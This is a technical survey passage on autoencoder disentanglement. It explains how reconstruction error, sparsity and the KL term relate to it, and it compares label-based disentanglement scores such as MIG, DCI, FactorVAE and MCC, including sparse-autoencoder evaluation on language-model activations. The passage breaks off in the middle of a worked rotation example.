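# Reconstruction error, sparsity and KL divergence as evidence of disentanglement in autoencoders

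## Autoencoders, latent units and the meaning of disentanglement

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to copy its input to its output through an intermediate code. It needs no labels, because each input is its own correct answer. Researchers have used autoencoders for decades to compress data, and they also use them to look for the causes behind the data, such as the position and size of an object in a picture or the topic of a sentence. These causes are called factors, and a code is disentangled to the degree that its separate coordinates correspond to separate factors.

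Disentanglement is hard to check when the underlying factors are unknown, so papers on autoencoders usually report quantities that can be measured without knowing them: how closely the output matches the input, how many coordinates of the code the network uses and, in one family of models, how far the code departs from a fixed probability distribution. Researchers disagree about how much evidence of disentanglement these quantities provide.

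An autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the input x, a list of D numbers such as the pixels of an image, into a code z of M numbers. Each coordinate of the code is called a latent. The decoder turns z into a list of D numbers, the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both the encoder and the decoder to reduce the reconstruction error, usually the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². In the classic use, M is much smaller than D, so the network can only do well by finding a compact description of the data. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that when the encoder and decoder are both linear, the best solution is principal component analysis, the textbook method for finding the few directions along which data varies most.

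Squared error does not favour representing each factor in its own latent. If a trained autoencoder's code is rotated and the reverse rotation is built into the decoder, the reconstruction error stays exactly the same, but each latent now holds a mixture of what the old latents held. Getting separate latents for separate factors therefore requires adding something to the loss or the architecture, and there are two main ways to do this.

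### The variational autoencoder

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, made the code random. For each input their encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent, and these define a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution over codes, the encoder distribution q(z|x). The network draws a code from it by computing z = μ + σε for each latent, where ε is fresh noise from a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the decoder works from that draw. A second distribution, the prior p(z), is the same for all inputs: a standard Gaussian in each latent, with the latents independent of one another. In its general form the loss is

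loss = E[ −log p(x|z) ] + β · KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

averaged over the data set. The first part is the expected reconstruction error. The decoder defines a probability for every possible input, and −log p(x|z) is large when the input that actually went in gets a low one; the E stands for an average over the random draws of z. (For a Gaussian decoder of fixed spread this is the squared error again, up to a scale and a constant.) The second part is the KL term with its weight β. A Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and it is zero only when the two coincide. For the Gaussians here it has an exact formula, a sum over the latents of

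½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

A latent that the encoder leaves at μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to this sum, but it also carries no information about the input, since the decoder receives only noise from it. A latent with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, which specifies a value precisely, adds about 3.8. Every latent that carries information therefore adds to the loss, in proportion to β.

Kingma and Welling's loss has β = 1, which makes it an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the data under the model. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016), in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, made β adjustable. They started from a constrained problem (reconstruct as well as possible while the KL divergence stays under some limit), in which β is the multiplier that enforces the limit. The loss has no term for the factors, but they hypothesised, drawing on theories of how the visual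 brain learns, that a tight limit would reduce redundancy in the code and that a prior with independent latents would make the learned latents more independent too.

After training, some latents usually carry information and the rest match the prior. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, explain why the same latents tend to be unused for every input. An unused latent feeds noise into the decoder, so training sets the decoder's weight on that latent to zero. This blocks the latent for all inputs, including those for which it might have been useful.

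### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder goes the other way on size. M can be far larger than D, but only a few latents may be non-zero on any one input. Peng and colleagues give the intuition: a whole data set may span a great many concepts, while a single sentence or image contains few of them. An early and still common loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the latents and λ sets the strength of the penalty. What researchers actually care about is L0, the average number of latents that are non-zero on one input, but a count gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so the sum of absolute values stands in for it.

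The substitute pulls down the values of latents that should be active as well as those that should be zero, a bias that *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) describes as shrinkage. Lu and colleagues explain that the network can also lower the penalty without making anything sparser, by making all its latents tiny and its decoder weights correspondingly huge. Designers prevent this by limiting the size of the decoder weights.

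Another design drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each input, setting the others to zero. With k fixed, the loss is just the reconstruction error. This TopK form has become common for language models. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) covers versions for GPT-2 small and GPT-4. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) fixed only the average number of latents kept per input across a batch, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.

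The code here is a fixed vector for each input, with no encoder distribution or prior, so there is no KL term. The set of active latents also changes from input to input, because a latent at exactly zero adds no noise for the decoder to suppress. This flexibility strongly affects the kind of factor each architecture can be expected to find.

### Two senses of disentanglement

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, observe that no formal definition of disentanglement is widely accepted. Still, the variational literature is fairly consistent in its intuition that a change in one factor should lead to a change in one latent. For Higgins and colleagues, each latent should be sensitive to one factor and relatively insensitive to the others. They had in mind a small number of factors, with every image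 having a value for each.

Testing this requires data with known factors. The standard choice is dSprites, which Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) released as a "unit test" of disentanglement (programmers' term for a small check of one function). Each 64 by 64 pixel image shows a white square, ellipse or heart in one of 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination occurs exactly once, which makes 737,280 images. The dataset lists colour as a sixth factor, but it is always white. Because a program drew the images from the factors, the factor values for each image are known. Locatello and colleagues later added harder variants, with random colours, noisy backgrounds, or patches of Munch's *The Scream* behind the shape.

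Higgins and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder with ten latents and β = 4 on such images. One latent tracked horizontal position, one vertical position and one size. Two tracked rotation, roughly as its sine and cosine, and the remaining five stayed at the prior. They called the result good but not perfect. It also shows that the ideal of one latent per factor is loose in practice. Rotation is circular, so one number cannot track it without a jump, and using two latents seems sensible. Shape got no latent of its own; Higgins and colleagues counted only the four continuous factors and left discrete ones for later work.

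In language-model interpretability, disentanglement is on a different scale, as researchers hope for thousands of latents that each respond to one concept. The autoencoder's input is a list of activations, the numbers that a layer of neurons inside a language model outputs as the model processes a token (a word or a piece of one). The factors are concepts in the text, and Peng and colleagues define a concept as a quality that may or may not be present in an input.

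Interpreting a model one neuron at a time does not work well, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation for such "polysemantic" neurons is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, meaning a combination of neurons. This is possible because a space of n dimensions can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but a number of nearly perpendicular ones that grows exponentially with n.

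*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in a tiny network trained to store five synthetic features, of unequal importance, in two dimensions. When all five were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposing pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

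Rarity matters because it makes the overlaps recoverable. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. Red, green and blue are three arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and any colour is the weighted sum of its arrows. A dark red, with red at 1/3 and the others at 0, lands on the point (1/3, 0). A salmon pink, with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3 each, lands on the same point because equal amounts of the three primaries cancel, so the point alone doesn't determine the colour. But if at most two of the three primaries may be present, the salmon is ruled out and each point corresponds to only one colour.

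They also prove how far this holds in a model where each concept is either present or absent. With d neurons and n concepts whose directions are well spread, one simple layer can identify the concepts present in almost every random combination of up to the order of d / log n concepts. A guarantee for every possible combination holds only up to about the order of √d concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate features that a network stores in superposition. Bricken and colleagues approximate each activation vector as a fixed offset plus a weighted sum of directions, one per latent, with the latents' values as the weights. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons. Superposition probably doesn't fully explain polysemantic neurons, though, because the same study found them even when the language model's own activations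 were forced to be sparse. To explain this, they consider one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so mixing features can lower the loss even without superposition. The sparse autoencoder's squared error does not necessarily favor mixing in this way, which is one reason to hope that its latents will be cleaner than neurons.

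The gap between the two senses may also bear on why disentanglement is hard. Elhage and colleagues point out that the variational literature often assumes that a small number of important variables explain the data. Orientation is one such variable. But if many rare features matter a lot in total, though little individually, a generative model would benefit from storing them in superposition. Ten latents that each represent one variable would miss most of these features.

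### Why language-model activations come without an answer key

A researcher can look up the factors of any dSprites image, but nobody has a list of the concepts in a language model's activations or knows how many there are. Elhage and colleagues say that there is no ground truth for what the features of real models are. The definition of a feature is also unsettled. Their working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, which they concede is slightly circular.

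Researchers can partly check what a latent represents if a program can recognise the concept. One of Bricken and colleagues' latents responds to Arabic script, which they could score automatically because its characters occupy known blocks of Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron whose activity best matches the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. This is impressive evidence for one latent, but that latent missed several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-". Another Arabic latent fired in exactly those places, so one concept had more than one latent. Bricken and colleagues also admit that they picked examples that were easy to analyse. Most latents are more like "text about fantasy games", for which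 a test would be much harder to write.

*Towards Monosemanticity* found no satisfactory single score to guide its work. A measure of total information, for example, sometimes favoured autoencoders with hundreds of non-zero latents per input over sparser ones. The paper relied instead on reading examples, toy models with known features, how often each latent fires, and the reconstruction error.

The last two of these are versions of numbers that nearly everyone reports. Reconstruction error is part of the loss in both architectures, and the KL term is the other part in a variational autoencoder, so every training run produces them. Counting latents takes one more pass over the data. For a sparse autoencoder the count is L0, and for a variational autoencoder it is the number of active latents, those whose encoded mean varies across the data set by more than some threshold. After training more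 than 12,000 variational models, Locatello and colleagues concluded that researchers seemingly cannot identify the well-disentangled ones without labels. The three numbers remain the usual ones to report because they require no labels and little computation beyond training.

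## Scores that use known factors, and the dispute over them

Researchers test whether the three label-free measures indicate disentanglement by comparing them, on data such as dSprites, with a score that uses the known factors. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, hoped that a reliable score of this kind could serve as a gold standard for testing label-free measures. More than a dozen such scores now exist, and they give conflicting results even for very simple codes. Much of the conflict comes from different ideas of what a disentangled code should look like, and some comes from defects in the scores.

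Write v₁, …, v_K for the factors and z₁, …, z_M for the latents.

### Scores that hold one factor fixed

Higgins and colleagues, who introduced β, also proposed one of the earliest scores. To compute this β-VAE score, a researcher picks a factor, such as size, and generates pairs of images that share a size but differ at random in everything else. The researcher encodes both images, takes the absolute difference between their mean codes, latent by latent, and averages it over many pairs. If a latent encodes only size, its average difference is zero. The list of M averages, labeled "size", makes one training example. The researcher repeats this many times with different factors, then trains a linear classifier to predict the fixed factor from the averages. The classifier's accuracy is the score, and guessing gives about 1/K.

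Kim and Mnih found a model that scored 100% on the β-VAE score while missing a factor. It used three latents for horizontal position, vertical position and size, and ignored orientation (they left shape out of the test). The classifier recognised each of the three encoded factors by a zero in its input, and named orientation whenever no zero appeared. A linear classifier can also combine latents, so a model can score well without separating the factors. In *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues generated codes by formula instead of training a model, so they knew exactly how the latents related to the factors. When every latent was an equal mixture of two factors, the β-VAE score was still perfect.

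Kim and Mnih's replacement, the FactorVAE score, uses a batch of images that all share one value of the chosen factor. They divide each latent by its standard deviation over the whole data set, compute its variance within the batch, and record only which latent varied least. A majority-vote classifier then assigns each latent the factor that was most often fixed when that latent varied least. The classifier has no settings to tune, and a missing factor now lowers accuracy because no latent stays constant when that factor is fixed.

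But recording only the lowest latent throws away how much lower it was. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, exploited this with three independent factors and three latents:

z₁ = 0.5v₁ + 0.4v₂ + 0.5v₃
z₂ = 0.4v₁ + 0.5v₂ + 0.5v₃
z₃ = 0.4v₁ + 0.4v₂ + 0.6v₃

Each latent thoroughly mixes the factors, yet the FactorVAE score is 1. Fixing v₁ leaves z₁ with about 62% of its variance and the other two latents with about 76%, and that difference is enough for the vote to identify the factor correctly. A perfectly disentangled code would also score 1, so even a high FactorVAE score is weak evidence of disentanglement.

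### Scores that start from a table

Most other scores begin with a table that has a row for each latent and a column for each factor. Each entry measures how much that latent reveals about that factor. The scores differ in how they fill in the table and how they reduce it to one number.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, filled it with mutual information, I(z; v) = H(v) − H(v|z). Here H(v) is the entropy of the factor, meaning the uncertainty about its value, and H(v|z) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the latent. Their mutual information gap, or MIG, is

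MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [ I(z_a; vₖ) − I(z_b; vₖ) ] / H(vₖ)

where z_a and z_b are the latents with the most and second-most information about vₖ. Chen and colleagues subtract the runner-up for two reasons. In a rotated code several latents carry a fair amount of information about the same factor, so the gap is small. The gap also shrinks when a second latent repeats what the first already holds.

SAP (separated attribute predictability) uses the same kind of gap but fills the table with a simpler quantity. For a continuous factor, each entry is the R² of a linear regression from one latent, which is the share of the factor's variance that the regression explains. Because the regression is linear, SAP can badly underrate nonlinear codes. Sepliarskaia and colleagues set each of two latents to the fifteenth power of its own factor, and although this code is perfectly one-to-one, its SAP score was only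 0.32.

The modularity score works along the rows. For each latent it finds the factor v* with the highest mutual information and computes

modularity of zⱼ = 1 − Σ I(zⱼ; vₖ)² / [ (K − 1) · I(zⱼ; v*)² ]

with the sum running over all the other factors. The result is then an average over latents.

DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) is a set of three scores. A regressor learns to predict each factor from the whole code, and the researcher reads off Rⱼₖ, the importance of latent j for predicting factor k. With a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, the importances are the sizes of the weights. With a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, they come from how useful each latent is in the trees' splits. Then

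disentanglement of zⱼ = 1 + Σₖ pⱼₖ log_K pⱼₖ, where pⱼₖ = Rⱼₖ / Σₖ Rⱼₖ

completeness of vₖ = 1 + Σⱼ qⱼₖ log_M qⱼₖ, where qⱼₖ = Rⱼₖ / Σⱼ Rⱼₖ

Disentanglement and completeness are each calculated as one minus an entropy. The overall disentanglement score weights each latent by its share of the total importance, so unused latents barely count. The overall completeness score is an unweighted average over factors. Informativeness measures how accurately the regressor predicts the factors.

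Suppose there are two factors and a latent's importance splits 90/10 between them. The entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469, so the latent's DCI disentanglement is 1 − 0.469 = 0.53, which seems low for a latent that mostly tracks one factor. If its mutual information splits in the same proportion, its modularity score is 1 − 0.1²/0.9² = 0.99. DCI disentanglement also depends on the number of factors, K, because K is the base of the logarithm. If there are ten factors and the other eight have zero importance, the same latent scores 0.86. DCI values from data sets with different numbers of factors are therefore hard to compare.

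Sepliarskaia and colleagues object to DCI's use of entropy. With eleven factors, they think a latent that gives 0.8 of its importance to one factor and 0.02 to each of the others deserves a high score. DCI gives it 0.6 because the remaining 0.2 is spread evenly across the other ten factors. They also show that DCI can score a code too high. In their example, one latent captures its factor perfectly, with importance 1, while a second has importances of only 0.09 and 0.01. The second latent has the same 90/10 split as our earlier example, but its weight in the average is so small that the overall score is 0.957, even though the code barely captures the second factor.

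I find the second objection weaker than the first, because informativeness exists to expose a factor that the code has lost.

 The trouble is that papers often report the disentanglement part alone; *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025), for example, focuses on it, alongside MIG and SAP.

### One factor in two latents, and two factors in one

If a code copies one factor into two latents, both latents tie for the highest mutual information with that factor, so its MIG is zero. DCI disentanglement can still be perfect, because each latent matters for only one factor.

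Carbonneau and colleagues tested these scores with four factors and eight latents, copying each factor into two latents. MIG and SAP were both 0.0. DCI with a random forest gave 1.0 for disentanglement, 1.0 for informativeness and 0.7 for completeness. Completeness was 0.7 because each factor's importance divides evenly between two of the eight latents, which gives 1 − log₈ 2 ≈ 0.67. When they used two factors with four copies of each, completeness fell to 0.4, but MIG was already zero and could not fall further.

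The scores diverge because at least three properties are in play:

- One factor per latent, which DCI calls disentanglement and others call modularity.
- One latent per factor, which goes by completeness or compactness.
- Information kept, which goes by informativeness or explicitness.

A code that stores a factor twice has the first and third properties but not the second. MIG combines the second and third in one number, so a low MIG may mean that the code lost a factor or stored it twice.

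How much the copies matter is partly a question of taste. There was a good reason for the two rotation latents in Higgins and colleagues' model, which were roughly a sine and a cosine. Carbonneau and colleagues scored a code of this kind and got a MIG of 0.0 and a DCI disentanglement of 1.0. They conclude that one factor per latent matters more in practice than one latent per factor, since many useful factors, such as a speaker's voice, don't fit in a single number. This seems right for most purposes, and it is a reason not to use MIG as the main measure.

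MIG can also fail in the opposite way, by scoring high when one latent holds all the factors. *FAVAE* (2019) reports that a large β can cause this on simple data. No second latent then carries any information, so the gap is wide. The study had to exclude such runs. Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, tested both kinds of failure on constructed codes with 50,000 samples. The last two rows show their own score, EDI.

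| Score | One latent per factor, one factor per latent | A factor spread over two latents | Two factors in one latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| MIG | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| SAP | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Modularity score | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| DCI disentanglement | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| DCI completeness | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| EDI modularity | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
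| EDI compactness | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

MIG is much higher for the shared latent than for the spread-out factor, and SAP is no lower for the shared latent than for a perfect code. (The 0.49 is about the average that one tied factor and one clean factor would give.) Sepliarskaia and colleagues had found that, of five common scores, only MIG was high for every code that should score high and low for the rest. But they tested it only against the standard of one latent per factor, which a code with everything in one latent can meet.

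Sepliarskaia and colleagues' own proposal, 3CharM, finds the latent that best isolates each factor, using the gap between that latent's best and second-best factors. Extra copies of a factor do not lower the score. Carbonneau and colleagues, who call the score DCIMIG, measured 1.0 for copied factors and count this as a failure to penalise copies. Sepliarskaia and colleagues require only that some subset of the latents isolate the factors, so 1.0 is correct by their definition.

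Researchers also disagree about whether a score should penalise a rotated code. Carbonneau and colleagues argue that a rotated version of a perfect code still keeps the factors independent, and that a good score should find the rotation that aligns the code with the factors. Chen and colleagues designed MIG to penalise rotated codes. If disentanglement means a separate latent for each factor, Chen and colleagues are right. The distinction matters because reconstruction error is the same for the original and rotated codes. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) reports that a rotated code gets 0.96 on the β-VAE score, 0.34 on FactorVAE, 0.17 on MIG and 0.40 on DCI disentanglement, with informativeness at 1.00.

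### The mean correlation coefficient

Work on identifiability, which asks when training can recover the true factors at all, mostly uses a different score. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) to a 2016 paper by Hyvärinen and Morioka. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) defines it in two steps. Compute the absolute correlation between every factor and every latent, then assign each factor a latent of its own so that the total correlation over the pairs is as large as possible. With π(k) as the latent assigned to factor k,

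MCC = (1/K) Σₖ |corr(vₖ, z_π(k))|

An extra copy of a factor does not lower the score, because the matching uses only one copy. Changes in order, sign or scale do not lower it either.

Papers often report MCC alongside the R² of a regression that predicts the factors from the whole code. *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026), for instance, uses MCC to test whether individual latents match individual factors and R² to test whether the whole code recovers them up to an allowed transformation. If the code is two independent factors of equal variance rotated by 45 degrees, each latent mixes both factors equally and has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with each. MCC is then 0.71, which may look respectable, and R² is 1.

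MCC is also useful when the factors are unknown. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders* describes computing it between the latents of two models trained from different random initialisations. A high value shows that training finds the same latents each time, but not that they match the true factors, since both runs could learn the same mixture of factors.

### Probes, bins and sample sizes

Several of these scores use a small model or an estimation procedure, and its settings can change the score. When Carbonneau and colleagues replaced the random forest in DCI with a lasso, completeness for copied factors rose from 0.7 to 1.0, because the lasso uses only one copy. On codes of pure noise, DCI with a lasso scored above 0.3 on both disentanglement and completeness. The lasso penalty sets some of the meaningless weights to zero, and the few that remain look like clean links between a latent and a factor.

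MIG needs no predictor, but it needs an estimate of mutual information, which usually means sorting each latent's values into bins. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) used 20 bins and 10,000 points, and took the encoder's means where the original score used random draws from the encoder. *Disentangling Learning Representations with Density Estimation* (2023) used 20 bins for dSprites and 50 for another data set. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) kept the name MIG but changed the formula, dividing the gap by the sum of the mutual informations instead of by the factor's entropy. If one latent holds a tenth of the information about a factor and the other latents hold none, the original formula gives 0.1 and the altered one gives 1.0.

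Binning also distorts MIG when a latent follows its factor along a curve. Carbonneau and colleagues, and later Julka and colleagues, tested one-to-one codes that always rise with the factor but follow increasingly sharp curves. As the curve sharpens, most samples fall into the middle few equal-width bins, so the estimated mutual information drops and MIG falls, even though the code still separates the factors perfectly.

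Studies disagree on how many labelled samples a score needs. Carbonneau and colleagues found 1,000 enough for a fair estimate from most scores, whereas Julka and colleagues put the figure nearer 10,000, and higher for DCI. For MCC, the number of latents also matters, because the matching picks the best of many correlations, some of which will be high by chance. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) measured an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise with half as many latents as samples. They warn against trusting MCC when the number of latents exceeds about a tenth of the number of samples, which easily happens with language models.

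The warning is sensible, but 0.83 is probably not typical. They derive that, with M latents and n samples, noise scores at least roughly √(2 log M / n), up to a constant. For 4,096 latents and 400 samples that is about 0.2, so the inflation seems to be worst in very small samples. They advise reporting the score of a random code next to the real one, which would show how inflated the score is in any given case.

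The choice of score affects which model a researcher would pick. Carbonneau and colleagues trained 36 variational autoencoders on each of two image data sets, using six values of β and six code sizes, and ranked them by each score. The rankings often agreed only weakly and sometimes ran in opposite directions. Locatello and colleagues measured the agreement on a much larger scale, across their 12,000 models. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with a random forest as the best all-round choice. They also advise reporting the three properties separately, for each factor, over repeated runs. However, this version of DCI is the slowest score they tested, and a badly tuned forest overfits and understates disentanglement.

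### Newer scores

Julka and colleagues designed EDI, the exclusivity disentanglement index, to fix specific faults in earlier scores. Each entry in their table is the mutual information between a latent and a factor, divided by the information that the whole code contains about that factor. They estimate both quantities by training a small neural network, so they don't need to bin the values. The exclusivity of a row or column is its largest entry minus the root mean square of the others. A latent with entries of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.8, between DCI's 0.53 and the modularity score's 0.99. If the latent in the eleven-factor objection has one entry of 0.8 and ten of 0.02, it scores 0.78 instead of 0.6, which is closer to what Sepliarskaia and colleagues wanted. EDI also caps each factor's contribution to modularity at 1, so that duplicate latents don't inflate the total.

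In their tests, EDI stayed at 1 on the curved codes and held up better than most scores under noise. But its compactness score depends heavily on the size of the code. With M latents, a factor with two perfect copies gets 1 − √(1/(M − 1)), which is 0 with two latents, 0.62 with eight and 0.97 with a thousand. DCI completeness has a milder form of the same problem, reaching 0.90 with a thousand latents. Neither would be much use for spotting duplicates in a very wide code.

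The evidence from trained models is also thin. Julka and colleagues ranked 45 models trained on Shapes3D, a set of computer-drawn scenes with six known factors. EDI agreed perfectly with the modularity score, but this is weak support because their own tests had shown that the modularity score gave 0.75 to codes with two factors in one latent. DCI agreed with few of the other scores. They suggest that DCI may have needed more tuning, but the comparison doesn't show which ranking was right.

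No new score has replaced the older ones. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) bases three of its ten measures for video and other sequences on DCI. *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations* (2026) keeps DCI in its main ranking but leaves out the modularity score because that score's chance level is too high.

### Correlated factors and the choice of factors

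Nearly all these tests assume that the factors vary independently, as they do in dSprites. In real data they often don't. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit, whose type and colour go together. Joshi and colleagues show that correlation can make an entangled code look disentangled. For example, the latents 2v₁ + v₂ and v₁ + 2v₂ have an MCC of 0.89 when the factors are independent with equal variance. If the factors have a correlation of 0.9, the MCC rises to 0.99, although the encoder has not changed. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, mixed codes reached 0.97 this way. DCI disentanglement errs in the opposite direction and can fall to near zero, where it is hard to tell a mixed code from one that has learned nothing.

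This complicates any claim that a method handles correlated data well. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) tested its method on Shapes3D with correlations introduced between one, two and three pairs of factors. The FactorVAE score was 0.975 without these correlations and 0.930, 0.997 and 0.965 with them, while the DCI score fell from 0.837 to about 0.80 in each case. There were three training runs per setting and results varied widely between runs, so these differences are compatible with no effect. Even a clear change could have come partly from the score rather than the method.

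Joshi and colleagues also tested codes with more latents than factors, as is normal for a sparse autoencoder. When several latents jointly encoded each factor, MCC fell from about 0.85 with twice as many latents as factors to about 0.65 with ten times as many, although the factors remained fully recoverable and DCI disentanglement stayed near 1. When the latents were instead linear mixtures of the factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to 0.80 as the code grew from 1.5 to ten times the number of factors. Neither score is reliable on its own for wide codes. R² was the steadiest of the three scores they focused on, but it cannot distinguish a mixed code from a separated one. Their experiments use constructed codes and leave out random encoders and discrete factors, so the results apply only indirectly to variational autoencoders.

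All of these scores also take their list of factors as given. Sepliarskaia and colleagues point out that either length and width or width and diagonal can describe a rectangle, and a code that is perfect for one list is mixed for the other. Joshi and colleagues use an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature fixes the resistance, and resistance and current fix the voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A code with latents for temperature and current keeps all the information, but a score based on four factors may rate it lower. Joshi and colleagues argue that the right level of description depends on what the code is for, and that nobody can work it out from the code alone.

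## What reconstruction error reveals

Every form of reconstruction error compares an input with the decoder's copy of it. The error is weak evidence of disentanglement, mainly because the calculation does not include the latents. It can still show that a code has lost information about the input, and in a variational autoencoder the choice of error affects which factors the model learns.

### Errors measured on the input

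The mean squared error averages the squared difference over the D values of the input and then over the data set. For a Gaussian decoder of fixed spread s, its exact relation to the negative log-likelihood is

−log p(x|z) = ‖x − x̂‖² / (2s²) + (D/2) log(2πs²)

In a variational autoencoder, halving s quadruples the weight of the squared error relative to the KL term, so the models in two papers may be quite different even if they use the same β. Averaging the squared error over pixels instead of summing it also shifts the balance, by a factor of D.

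For images whose pixels lie between 0 (black) and 1 (white), many papers use a Bernoulli decoder instead. It treats x̂ᵢ as the probability that pixel i is white:

−log p(x|z) = −Σᵢ [ xᵢ log x̂ᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) log(1 − x̂ᵢ) ]

A white pixel that the decoder draws as almost black can add an arbitrarily large amount to the Bernoulli error, but at most 1 to the squared error. The Bernoulli error is also above zero for a perfect copy of a grey pixel (log 2, about 0.69, for mid-grey), so a positive value doesn't necessarily mean that the copy is flawed.

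Raw squared error is hard to compare between language models, or even between layers of one model, because later layers tend to have larger activations, as *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) points out. The fraction of variance explained removes the scale. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

A decoder that always outputs the average input scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) uses the variance of x − x̂ in the numerator instead. This version ignores any error that is the same for every input, so the score can be slightly higher.

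### Errors measured on a language model's output

Some errors in an activation matter much more than others to the rest of the language model. Researchers therefore also replace the activation with its reconstruction, let the model finish its computation and examine its predictions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, use the fraction of loss recovered:

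loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

H is the model's ordinary next-token prediction loss, H* is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. If these are 3.0, 3.3 and 12, the score is (12 − 3.3)/(12 − 3.0) ≈ 0.97, even though a rise of 0.3 in the loss means that the model gives the correct token about a quarter less probability on a typical prediction. The score is this high because setting a whole layer to zero raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. The score can also exceed 1, because a reconstruction sometimes improves the predictions.

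Two models can have the same loss while predicting different tokens, so a second score compares the predictions directly. With P for the original model's distribution over the next token, P* for the distribution with the reconstruction and P₀ for the one with zeros, *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* gives it as

KL score = 1 − KL(P ‖ P*) / KL(P ‖ P₀)

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) write both divergences in the opposite order in *C²R*, which affects the values. If P splits evenly between two tokens and P* splits 90/10, KL(P‖P*) is 0.51 and KL(P*‖P) is 0.37. Both papers describe SAEBench's measures, so the difference may be only in notation, but readers should check before comparing such scores across papers.

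This KL score shares only its formula with the KL term of a variational autoencoder. It compares two distributions over tokens, and the latents affect it only through the reconstruction, so it measures reconstruction and provides no separate information about the code.

Jin and colleagues' results show how little the KL score can reveal. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on the language model Gemma-2-2B, with five runs each, and the average KL scores all fell between 0.960 and 0.963. Absorption rates, however, ranged from 0.036 to 0.191. Absorption is a fault in which a general latent such as "starts with S" fails to fire on a word like "short" because a more specific latent fires instead. The autoencoder with the least absorption also had the lowest KL score, though only slightly.

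Reconstruction measures remain popular partly because their results are steady. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found that reconstruction measures distinguish sparse autoencoders more clearly, relative to noise, than any other measure in SAEBench.

### Why scrambled latents reconstruct equally well

Rotations are not the only changes to a code that a decoder can reverse. Write e for the encoder and d for the decoder, so that x̂ = d(e(x)), and take any invertible map T, meaning a map that some other map T⁻¹ undoes exactly. Now build a new autoencoder whose encoder computes T(e(x)) and whose decoder applies T⁻¹ before d. Its reconstruction is

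d(T⁻¹(T(e(x)))) = d(e(x))

which is the old reconstruction, for every input. All the measures above depend only on x and x̂, so all of them stay the same, however badly T scrambles the latents.

A rotation by 45 degrees is a simple case. Suppose that z₁ holds an object's horizontal position and z₂ holds its size. The new latents are

z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

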